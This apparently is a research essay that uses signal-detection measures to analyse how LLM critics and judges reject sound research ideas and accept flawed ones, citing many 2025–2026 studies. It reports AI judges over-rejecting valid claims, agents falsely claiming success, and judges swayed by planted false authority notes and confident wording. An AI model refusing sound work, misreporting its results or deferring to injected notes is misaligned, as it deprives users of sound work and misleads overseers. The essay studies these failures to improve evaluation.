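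They also wrote each prompt at three levels of clarity: a vague priority, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions plus a default for uncertain cases, such as refusing when unsure. The threshold moved towards refusal at each step, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). This fits the suspicion that "reject unless" accounts for much of the effect of a strict critique prompt. The evidence is weaker for the three frontier models, which were each tested on only about 30 requests. The d′ values also suggest that recognising a dangerous request is easier than finding a flaw in a research design.

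*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that label content safe or unsafe. Replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer and more detailed prompts cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4% with little change in accuracy.

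Prompting does not always move a threshold this neatly. Cacioli gave two of the small models a system prompt that told them to be conservative. The prompt barely moved the threshold, by 0.11 at most, but it lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The models also began refusing to answer about one question in ten. Cacioli interprets these results as a sign that the prompt disrupted the models' processing. This was an exploratory test on models far weaker than current ones, but the loss of sensitivity resembles what happened to most of the critics in the table above.

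### What a charitable reading could change

In this picture, a lenient verdict moves the line to the left, while a charitable reading changes the humps. Sound ideas that the critic misunderstands form a tail on the left of the sound hump. Reading them correctly moves them across the line, which gives the critic a better tradeoff curve. Charitable reading may help in at least some tasks, since Jin and Chen point out that models reviewing code can infer constraints that don't exist.

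The same instruction can also move the flawed hump if the critic repairs flawed plans while restating them. If restating improves sound and flawed ideas by the same amount, D and A change exactly as they would with a lower threshold. Cacioli found a related problem with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Temperature was supposed to change only the threshold, but it also changed the answers whose confidence was being measured, so sensitivity and threshold moved together.

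The best evidence on removing misunderstandings comes from the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Five models each judged 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that has to meet several criteria. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When it broke one, the customer reviews shown to the model always included one that revealed the violation. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own checking, from no account to a step-by-step report in which it claimed to have verified the criterion at issue. They also varied whether each review named the restaurant it described. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgements.

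When the reviews had no names on them, more elaborate accounts raised D, the share of correct recommendations the models rejected, from 39% with no account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Over the four levels of detail, d′ was 2.42, 2.25, 2.66 and 2.68, while c went from 0.94 to 1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts made the models more suspicious without making them less able to spot errors. They count rejection as the yes response, so their values of c have the opposite sign, but d′ is the same either way.

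The rise in D is well supported, but it is less certain that d′ stayed steady. With the two most elaborate accounts, the models accepted none of roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the estimated d′ of about 2.7 depends on the correction for extreme rates. If the true A were 1%, d′ would be about 2.1. Because these errors were so easy to catch, they are a poor test of whether a critic's discrimination has changed.

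Adding the restaurant names had the effect one would want from charitable reading. Without the names, the model's stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With them, that reason disappeared. At the most elaborate account, D fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-Next, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax M2.5 and from 58% to 30% for Gemma 3. The models still caught nearly all the errors, and no model accepted more than 5.3% of the flawed recommendations in any condition. The published values of c imply that Qwen3-Next accepted none of its 57 flawed recommendations at that level, with or without the names.

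So D fell by 31 points with no visible rise in A, which is what moving to a better curve would look like. But zero out of 57 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so a small rise is still possible. Supplying the names also differs from using a charitable prompt, because the names gave the models new information, whereas a charitable prompt asks the critic to work out the author's meaning from the same text. If the student with the arithmetic problems writes only "matched insertions", asking the student what that means is closer to what Chen and colleagues did than telling the critic to be generous is.

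Even with the names, Qwen3-Next's D rose from 25% to 65% as the accounts grew more elaborate. In about half of the wrongful rejections that remained across the five models, the model treated a criterion as failed because no review had confirmed it. Better understanding doesn't prevent this error, but a more lenient rule for missing evidence might.

A model's confidence does not always help identify its wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. For Gemma 3, the averages were 75.6 and 91.3. Rechecking only low-confidence rejections could therefore correct a fair number of Gemma 3's wrong rejections but almost none of Qwen3-Next's.

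### Comparing D at the same A

We can test whether a charitable prompt improves judgement by comparing its D with the D that the plain critic would have if we loosened its threshold until it accepted the same share of flawed ideas. If the two are equal, the charitable wording has done no more than a lower threshold would.

The invented strict critic from the first section had an A of 0.20 and a D of 0.40, or 0.50 and 0.15 with a lower threshold. Suppose a charitable prompt raises its A to 0.35. On the plain critic's curve, that A goes with a D of about 0.25. If the charitable prompt also gives a D of 0.25, the critic dismisses 15 fewer of every 100 sound ideas, but its judgement is no better, because lowering the threshold would have had the same effect on both rates. If D were 0.15, the charitable prompt would have saved ten more sound ideas per hundred than a lower threshold could at the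 same A. If D were 0.30, the prompt would have made the critic's judgement worse, even though D had fallen from 0.40 and a user would probably be pleased with the result.

The data from Ho and colleagues contain an exact match of this kind between two models. Under the neutral prompt, Kimi and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted 86.2% of the flawed proposals, but Kimi dismissed 15.4% of the sound ones and Gemini dismissed 1.6%. Gemini was therefore the better judge at that level of leniency, and this conclusion requires no assumption about bell curves.

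Two prompts for one model will rarely have the same A. The plain critic usually has to be run at several thresholds so that its D at the charitable prompt's A can be interpolated. The prompts should also be compared near the A that the user could tolerate, because their tradeoff curves can cross. A charitable prompt may dismiss fewer good ideas than the plain critic when both accept half the flawed ideas, but more when both accept a tenth.

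### Why two prompt settings are not enough

Similar d′ values from one run each of the plain and charitable prompts are not enough to conclude that only the threshold moved. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that conclusion looks reasonable at first. Its judges compare two answers and may call a tie, and the strict prompt sets a higher bar for preferring either answer. On 102 tasks, each shown in both orders, the strict prompt changed Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts from 168 correct, 35 wrong and 1 tie to 120 correct, 16 wrong and 67 ties. Both correct and wrong choices turned into ties, as they would if the judge had only become more cautious.

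However, most of the loss came from one of the two orders. With the answers in that order, the judge's success rate fell from 87% to 46%, and in the reverse order only from 78% to 72%. A higher bar for merit shouldn't depend so much on which answer comes first. A second model, Qwen3.6, called more ties under the strict prompt but also made more wrong choices, 28 against 23, when extra caution alone should only have reduced them. (A difference of five could easily be chance.)

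The current version of the paper says that a stricter prompt may move the judge's threshold, reduce its resolution (its ability to see differences), or do both. Comparing two prompts can't settle which, because each prompt gives a single operating point and many curves pass through any one point. For example, Opus's two points fit either two curves with humps of equal width or one curve with humps of unequal width, and the error rates alone give no reason to prefer either. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that prompting moves the threshold and leaves resolution unchanged.

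A small enough study will nearly always find no significant difference in d′, so that result doesn't show that d′ stayed the same. To support the claim that d′ is unchanged, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they decide in advance how large a change would matter and then test whether the data rule out a change that large.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports such a test on models deciding whether using a tool is warranted. The researchers moved the threshold without any prompt, by training four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activations had been shifted towards acting. None of the four showed a significant change in sensitivity, but the equivalence test confirmed this for only two and was inconclusive for the others. On other benchmarks, the researchers used the probabilities the models gave to each answer to calculate the area under the tradeoff curve,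 which doesn't depend on the threshold. It stayed within 0.02 of its old value in every case. Training the same models on correct answers did raise sensitivity, and accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement didn't carry over consistently to other benchmarks.

Even a large set of labelled ideas may be too small to show that a prompt left discrimination unchanged. Ho and colleagues' set has 1,099 proposals, but with a standard error of about 0.14, an equivalence test at the usual 5% level couldn't show that Opus's d′ had changed by less than 0.2, even if the two measured values had been identical.

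## Why unconventional good ideas are dismissed more often

A critic with a low average D may still dismiss many of the unusual good ideas it sees if it rates ideas with sound methods lower because they are unfamiliar. The evidence that AI critics do this is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a critic's scores for each kind of idea follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar sound ideas average 7, unfamiliar sound ideas average 6, and flawed ideas average 5. The unfamiliar sound ideas have equally good methods and lose a point only because they look strange. (All these numbers are invented.)

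| Passes an idea scoring | D, familiar | D, unfamiliar | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 or more | 31% | 69% | 7% |
| 5.5 or more | 7% | 31% | 31% |

At a threshold of 6.5, the critic dismisses 31% of familiar sound ideas and more than twice that share of unfamiliar ones, even though it applies the same standard to every idea and its prompt doesn't mention novelty. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 reduces the dismissal rate for unfamiliar sound ideas to 31%, but raises the share of flawed ideas accepted from 7% to 31%.

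No single threshold removes the difference in dismissal rates, because the critic separates familiar sound ideas from flawed ones with a d′ of 2, but unfamiliar sound ideas from flawed ones with a d′ of only 1.

### Do models mark down unusual work?

The closest evidence comes from finished papers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) collected 28,033 papers, mostly submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS, and had nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) score them from 1 to 10. For papers with citation records, it compared the scores with the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier work it built on.

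More disruptive papers tended to get lower scores from both humans and models. The correlation was −0.09 for human reviewers and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest effect. Both correlations are weak, and the one for gpt-oss-120b seems to be based on far fewer than 28,033 papers, since a later test on the same set covered 976 papers for one model and 339 for gpt-oss-120b.

The correlation also mixes sound papers with flawed ones, so it doesn't measure a difference in D. Perhaps the disruptive papers were worse on average. Disruptive papers also aren't necessarily unfamiliar. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that novelty and disruption are negatively correlated across 41 million journal articles. In Akella and colleagues' data, most models' scores rose very slightly with a paper's novelty, measured by how unusual its combination of sources was, while human scores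 fell slightly.

The result for human reviewers may depend on which disruption index is used. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied a newer index to ICLR submissions and found almost no correlation with review scores (within 0.005 of zero). Values of the older index clustered near 0 and 1 in that study because Huang counted only citations between ICLR papers. Akella and colleagues took their values from a much larger citation database, which should reduce the clustering. It is unknown whether the models' scores would still be lower for disruptive papers if disruption were measured differently.

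If models could identify good papers that human reviewers had missed, that would count against the idea that models penalise unusual work. Akella and colleagues built a test set that included papers that reviewers scored low but that later became highly cited. Counting papers in the top 1% of their field by citations as hits, gpt-oss-120b scored a hit above a non-hit about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for human reviewers, 53% for Qwen3-Next and 50% for guessing. These figures cover the whole test set, with no separate rate for the hits that reviewers had missed, so they don't show whether the model scored any of those highly. Citations are also a doubtful measure of whether a paper is sound.

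### The skepticism trap

Labels for whether a causal claim is valid are more reliable than labels for whether a paper is good. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested five models on 100 short cases in which someone draws a causal conclusion from evidence. The conclusion was valid in 50 cases and invalid in the other 50.

| Model | D (50 valid claims) | A (50 invalid claims) |
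|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 4% |

Chang calls the pattern in the last two rows the skepticism trap. Haiku caught 48 of the 50 invalid claims but also rejected 30 of the 50 valid ones. With so few cases, its true D could be from about 45% to 74%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.0, so Haiku could tell valid from invalid claims reasonably well but had a very strict threshold. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, it would have made each type of error about 23% of the time.

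The experiment didn't vary how familiar the claims were, so it can't show that models penalise novelty. If anything, it shows that a model can dismiss most valid claims without such a penalty. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the valid cases as standard designs, such as randomised trials and lotteries.

Their benchmark has 5,147 cases, but they demonstrate the skepticism trap on the same 100 cases and report the same rates, so their result is not a replication. They also use the name Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the model that Chang calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear which of the two had a D of 40%.

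Geng and colleagues found the opposite problem on 1,000 other causal cases. Five models identified the flaw in 77% to 91% of them, but in about half of all cases a model identified the flaw and still gave a final answer that didn't reflect it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this 55% of the time. So a model's apparent harshness can depend heavily on the kind of case, and a high D on valid causal claims is weak evidence of a high D on unusual research plans.

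### Models that approve too much

Most of the evidence on research material suggests that critics are too approving. Under a neutral prompt, the average model in Ho and colleagues' study accepted 74% of the flawed proposals. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, gave models research ideas along with related work and found that they also rarely called an idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six newer models on the same benchmark, which has 1,381 ideas with human novelty ratings from 1 to 5. These models mostly avoided both ends of the scale.

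Sounding novel may even help an idea. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to judge 200 AI-generated ideas, then checked whether similar papers appeared over the following 30 months and how successful those papers were. Among the 100 ideas generated with access to earlier literature, those rated more novel tended to do worse on this measure (a correlation of −0.29). The good ideas that the judge underrated tended to be concrete and technical, such as a plan to make image generation more efficient by combining known techniques. The judge marked that plan down for looking incremental, so it penalized familiarity rather than unfamiliarity.

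However, Jiang's measure can't identify good ideas that nobody pursued, because any idea that matches no later paper scores zero. Highly unconventional ideas are probably the least likely to match one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that grand wording raises this judge's scores than that unfamiliar methods do.

Human experts show something closer to the mechanism in the invented example. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, sent preprint authors AI-generated hypotheses based on the authors' own papers. The 6,749 authors who took part, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, returned 25,139 sets of ratings. (The "negate" in the title refers to how rarely models propose that an effect doesn't exist. It has nothing to do with rejecting ideas.)

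Authors cared most about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness to adopt the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Novelty helped a little when the other ratings were equal, but they usually weren't. Authors rated hypotheses less like their own as more novel, but also as less feasible and less likely to be true. Since probability had the largest weight, unfamiliarity could reduce willingness to adopt a hypothesis more than novelty increased it.

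These were judgements of plausibility and appeal, not of soundness. A critic with the authors' preference would wrongly dismiss good ideas if it confused plausibility with soundness.

In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research also judged the hypotheses on the authors' scale, but their scores clustered in the upper middle. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 on a scale from 1 to 9. Their correlation with the authors' ratings did not exceed 0.35 on any dimension.

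### Lenient on average, harsh on the unusual

A critic can be far too approving overall and still penalise unusual ideas. Adding three points to all its scores would make it pass many more ideas but leave the score gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones unchanged. The models that Akella and colleagues tested typically scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers. This inflation is compatible with the negative correlation between scores and disruption, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

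Correcting the inflated scores may not change the ranking either. Akella and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that most papers deserve a score between 4 and 7, and had it reason for longer. Its average error against human scores fell from 1.88 to 1.13 points on 339 papers. If such a correction lowers all scores equally, disruptive papers stay just as far behind.

Lowering the invented critic's threshold to 4.5 makes it about as lenient as the average model under Ho and colleagues' neutral prompt. It accepts 69% of flawed ideas and dismisses only 0.6% of familiar sound ideas and 6.7% of unfamiliar ones. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar sound ideas, its average D is below 4%, but that average doesn't show that more than nine in ten of the sound ideas it dismisses are unfamiliar.

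Mean D in Ho and colleagues' study was 8.2% under the neutral prompt. If a fifth of the sound proposals were unusual and every dismissal was of an unusual one, D for the unusual proposals would be 41%. The average doesn't rule out this possibility, though it is the most extreme one and there is no particular reason to believe it.

### Measuring D by novelty group

Anyone who suspects that a critic penalises unfamiliarity should report D separately for familiar and unfamiliar sound ideas. Novelty raters shouldn't know the soundness label or the critic's verdict, and they should rate only how far the idea is from existing work, not how promising it looks. Otherwise they may score ideas they like as more novel, and the familiar and unfamiliar groups will differ in quality as well as novelty.

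A single language model shouldn't assign the novelty groups. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families on ideas from ICLR 2026, 154 novel and 145 less so. They also paired each novel idea with one written by an AI model and asked the models which was novel. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer on 55.8% of the pairs.

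The same wording doesn't suit every model either. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the prompt's warnings against crediting trivial novelty, GPT-5.4 improved at classifying single human-written ideas, while Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. Giving the judge related papers helped only some models, and it sometimes made a novel idea seem unoriginal. In one case, a judge first rated a combination of two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, but dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients after being given separate papers on each concept.

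Their labelling method is more useful than the judges they tested. They had Claude Opus 4.6 extract the passages where human reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50. But they also required the novel papers to be accepted with top ratings and the less novel ones to be rejected with poor ratings. This suits a test of novelty judges but would bias a comparison of D, because nearly all the sound ideas would be in the novel group. To compare D, one could keep the passages, drop the rating and acceptance requirements, and take novelty from one reviewer and soundness from another. Schopf and Färber's benchmark could also serve if someone labelled its ideas for soundness.

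The unfamiliar ideas labelled as sound may be closer to the borderline than the familiar ones, so the two groups should have similar soundness scores. Each group also needs roughly 250 sound ideas for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a D of 5% and a D of 12%.

A paired test would avoid some of these difficulties. Each pair would contain a sound plan and a copy with the same design but a stranger claim, as in the earlier example of the word "purple". If the critic passes the ordinary version and rejects the stranger one much more often than the reverse, the strangeness of the claim is the likely cause.

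### Correcting for unfamiliarity alone

A general request for charity lowers the threshold for every idea. A narrower instruction would target only the penalty for being unfamiliar:

> Do not penalize an idea because its claim or method is unfamiliar or surprising.
> Hold it to the standard you would apply to a familiar idea with the same design.

There seems to be no published test of such an instruction on sound and flawed research ideas, but the example of the invented critic shows when it could help. Suppose the instruction works perfectly and restores the lost point. It has to restore it for every unfamiliar idea, including the flawed ones, because the critic has no way to identify the sound ones in advance. The result therefore depends on whether unfamiliar flawed ideas had lost a point too. If they had, their average score before the correction was 4 instead of 5.

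| | D, familiar | D, unfamiliar | A, familiar | A, unfamiliar (had lost no point) | A, unfamiliar (had lost a point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 6.5 | 31% | 69% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| Threshold 5.5 for all ideas | 7% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 7% |
| Threshold 6.5, unfamiliar ideas gain a point | 31% | 31% | 7% | 31% | 7% |

The narrow correction works well if the critic marked down all unfamiliar ideas equally. It lowers D for unfamiliar ideas to 31% while A stays at 7% or less in both groups. If half the sound ideas and half the flawed ones are unfamiliar, lowering the threshold for all ideas to reach the same overall A would leave an average D of 39%. The narrow correction therefore prevents eight more dismissals per hundred sound ideas.

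If unfamiliar flawed ideas had never lost a point, however, the correction would raise overall A to 19%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same A would give an average D of 29%, slightly better than the correction's 31%. In that case, the critic would be worse at telling sound ideas from flawed ones when they are unfamiliar, and adding a point wouldn't change that. It would only spread the dismissals more evenly, from 13% of familiar and 45% of unfamiliar sound ideas to 31% of each. Someone looking mainly for unconventional ideas might still want the correction.

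Measuring A as well as D in each novelty group can distinguish the two cases before anyone writes a new prompt. If the critic already accepts fewer unfamiliar flawed ideas than familiar ones of similar quality, the narrow correction is worth trying first.

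## Why confidently stated flawed ideas are accepted

Confident wording can lead a critic to rate a flawed idea more highly. A charitable prompt could make this worse because it tells the critic to trust the author wherever the text leaves something open, and the author's confidence gives the critic more reason to do so.

### A flawed plan and a charitable critic

Suppose the student with the arithmetic problems drops the control and submits this:

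> We will add a sentence containing an irrelevant number to each of 500 word problems and compare the model's accuracy before and after. We have verified that the added sentences do not affect difficulty in any other way. This experiment follows established practice in robustness testing and will show conclusively that irrelevant numbers impair arithmetic.

Without the control, the plan can't test the claim. The student says the added sentences have no other effect but doesn't describe any check.

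A critic told to give the benefit of the doubt might begin by summarising the plan as a comparison of problems "with and without an irrelevant number". This fills a gap in the student's favour, because the same words would describe a plan with a control. Next, the critic looks for other explanations of a drop in accuracy and thinks of the extra sentence. This is the right objection, but the critic lets the error through by accepting the author's claim to have "verified" that it isn't a problem. Finally, the critic rates the design as rigorous because it has a clear hypothesis, a decent sample and an established method. A version with the control would have had all of these too, so they are no evidence that this version is sound.

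If the student had written "we have not checked whether the added sentences matter for other reasons", the critic would probably have asked for a control, even though the design would have been the same.

Each experiment below relates to at least one of these steps, and most used ordinary review prompts. None varied the critic's charity and the author's confidence together, so the claim that charity makes the problem worse remains an inference.

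### Confident and hedged versions of the same paper

The closest test of assertive wording uses finished papers. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hedged version of each of 504 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, with the same scientific content. Six models reviewed each version separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than they scored the hedged version higher, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0.

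The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a cutoff of 4.5 out of 10, it accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 5.6% and 1.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash often changed its decision, but in both directions (15.1% and 10.1%). Many of those changes are probably noise, because its scores for an identical paper typically vary by more than a point.

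Most of the difference seems to come from a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. They scored below the originals with all six models, whereas the confident versions beat the originals with only two. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores for each of the three models tested this way. Removing words of emphasis such as "clearly" had a significant effect only on Sonnet. So authors gain little by sounding more confident than is usual in academic prose, but may lose a good deal by sounding much less confident. A critic of research ideas with this bias would dismiss more good ideas from candid authors (a higher D) and accept more flawed ideas from confident ones (a higher A).

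Five of the six models also preferred the confident version among the rejected papers alone. But conferences reject papers for many reasons, so these figures don't measure A. The hedged rewrites also scored somewhat lower on an automated test of factual consistency with the originals, and a few may have weakened the claims themselves.

Judges of AI agents' work may similarly penalise candour. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges rated failed runs as more failure-like when the agent admitted failure than when it wrongly claimed success.

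### Style and substance in research ideas

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tests research ideas directly. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 15 variants of each of 600 ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers. Some variants change only the style, for example by adding grand language or overconfidence. Others change the substance by adding useful detail, removing support or introducing a logical flaw. The "Confident Flaw" variant combines flawed reasoning with overconfident wording, so it is well suited to testing whether confidently stated flaws are accepted, but the main results pool it with other weak ideas.

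When a strong idea in plain wording competed with a weak one in persuasive wording, four general-purpose judges scored the strong idea higher 55.4% of the time on average. Qwen3.5-4B did so 85% to 94% of the time, depending on the background literature it received, but Llama-3.1-8B did so only 1% to 25% of the time. The measure counts ties as failures, so a judge that gives every idea the same score gets zero, and 55.4% isn't directly comparable with guessing.

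In a separate set of pairs that differed in substance, without the added persuasive wording, these judges scored the better version higher only 50.4% of the time. Many of them apparently missed the difference in substance, so persuasive wording may not have been their main problem.

Changing only the style moved scores by an average of 0.566 points compared with a neutral paraphrase. Clarity scores moved most, which may be reasonable, but feasibility scores moved second most, even though rewording a plan doesn't make it more feasible. This average doesn't distinguish increases from decreases and includes ordinary variation between runs, so it can't show how much confident wording raises scores.

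Telling the judges to consider the influence of style hardly improved their average success against persuasive wording (57.1%), and it made Qwen3.5-4B worse. A small model trained to label each idea's style for the judge raised the average to 89.9%. Apart from DeepSeek-V3.2, all the judges were small or mid-sized, so the strongest current models could behave differently.

### High scores for finished papers

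Better presentation can also raise the scores of complete papers. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, repeatedly revised the presentation of more than 500 preprints without changing the methods, experiments or results. Scores from three AI reviewers rose by 1.21 points out of 10 on average, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. The procedure kept the best version after several rounds of review, so luck may explain part of the gain. Scores for papers with a concrete gap in their evidence levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5.

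In 31.6% of the rounds, the reviewers' criticisms became harsher, and in some of those rounds the score still rose. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found the same conflict between criticism and score when AI reviewers judged fabricated papers. The reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of the papers, often after raising concerns about integrity. Adding an explicit integrity check to the review increased both the warnings and the acceptances.

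Fluency probably contributes too. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with papers that an AI system wrote on the same topics. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. An AI reviewer nevertheless accepted 78% of its papers and 49% of the human ones. In the 15 pairs with the largest gap in scores, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%.

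The average scores were 6.21 and 5.94, only 0.28 points apart, but because the cutoff was 6, the difference in acceptance was large. When a model polished 40% of the text in human papers, in edits meant to leave the content unchanged, their average rose from 5.69 to 5.94, so wording may explain much of the gap. However, the 78% isn't A for research ideas, since a plan can be sound even if nobody has carried it out.

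*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) measured both the scores models gave papers and the errors they detected. Two models that can read text and images reviewed 165 ICLR submissions. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. Given only the text, the models scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2, so their scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones.

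Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts and left the contradicting evidence in place. In one type of error, a paper claimed to train and evaluate on the same data, while its setup section still described separate sets. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. Supplying the figures raised the review scores but lowered detection. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway, which is an extreme form of gap-filling. The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, are well behind current ones, which would probably detect more of the errors.

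### Claims that a check exists

Code audits give better evidence of how a model responds to a claim that a check exists, because the claim can be verified against the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions and notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely reported that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. A false acceptance here means calling a vulnerable function safe.

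When given true notes, deepseek-chat accepted 25% of the vulnerable functions, compared with 36% when given false assurances about the same operations. Acceptance rose by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. But false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations tested. The models often looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function.

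By a conservative count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could therefore have caught most of the false assurances, but it often didn't check them.

Instructions in the audit prompt didn't reliably fix this. Presenting assurances as claims to verify worked well on the first set of functions, but on a second set the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Verifying the claims in a separate call and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted cut deepseek-chat's false acceptances from 46% to 34% on new functions. The improvement for a second model was half as large and not significant.

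A warning label can also increase false alarms. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked whether cited documents were still in force. They missed more outdated documents when they had an incomplete official record than when they had only the texts. Labelling the record as unverified brought three of the four judges most of the way back to relying on the texts, but their false alarms also returned.

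### When claims of checking backfire

In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, detailed accounts of checking made models more suspicious. This seems to contradict Liu and Gao, but in the restaurant experiment a customer review always exposed the violation. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents deciding whether to act on a record. When the user made a false claim that a search result could refute, the agents acted in under a third of cases, compared with about two thirds when the user made no claim. The claim gave them something specific to look up, and they opened the relevant records about three times as often.

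Self-reports may also matter less when judges can see the work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed three judges a coding agent's code and randomly varied whether they also saw its final message. Seeing the message did not significantly increase any judge's acceptance of failed code.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, varied whether verifiers could see the facts that refuted a false answer. In one case, a search tool returned 20 documents without indicating that another 4,752 matched, so an assistant could wrongly report that the archive contained only 20. Verifiers judged 46 such false answers. Without the missing facts, they accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. With the facts, they accepted 61% when asked about support but none when asked about correctness. The verifiers therefore rejected all the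 false answers only when they had the refuting facts and were asked a question that made those facts relevant.

A research proposal rarely offers such evidence. Nothing in the student's plan contradicts "we have verified", and the only sign of the flaw is a missing control. Liu and Gao point out that refuting an alarm requires finding a check, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that there isn't one. This may be why GPT-5.4 caught nearly all of Ho and colleagues' planted mismatches, which were in plain view, but accepted a third of the natural flaws.

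A false claim can sway a judge even when the judge has decisive evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts made by judges with tools. In two Claude judges, most of the harmful changes came when the judge checked the evidence, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. An author vouching for their own plan has less authority than the note's supposed source, but a sentence such as "our statistician has approved the design" might have some of the same effect.

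The form of the assurance also matters. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested false claims about invented people, which the judges could not refute. The judges accepted at most 1% of the claims on their own, but one judge, Gemini Flash, accepted 93% after seeing a single unverified report. An author's mention of a successful pilot study may therefore persuade a critic far more than "we are confident".

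### Separating the author's confidence from the critic's

The effect of confident wording on A can be measured with plans that have a known flaw, each written once modestly and once confidently, with the same design. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts should confirm that neither version describes a control or check that the other lacks. The critic then judges each version in a separate conversation. Sound plans need to be tested the same way, because wording that raises A may also lower D.

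Here are invented results for 100 flawed and 100 sound plans. The critic reports its certainty from 1 to 5.

| | Passed, certainty 4–5 | Passed, certainty 1–3 | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, modest wording | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Flawed, confident wording | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound, modest wording | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Sound, confident wording | 60 | 25 | 15 |

Confident wording raises the share of flawed ideas accepted (A) from 30% to 50% and lowers the share of good ideas dismissed (D) from 25% to 15%, much as a lower threshold for acceptance would. Each plan has a confident and a modest version, so a significance test should use only the plans whose two versions received different verdicts. If 24 flawed plans passed only in the confident version and 4 only in the modest one, so uneven a split would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

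An author's confidence may be some evidence of quality in ordinary submissions. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026) found that models were overconfident about their own proposals but still ranked them somewhat better than chance. In matched pairs, confidence is not evidence of quality because both versions have the same flaw.

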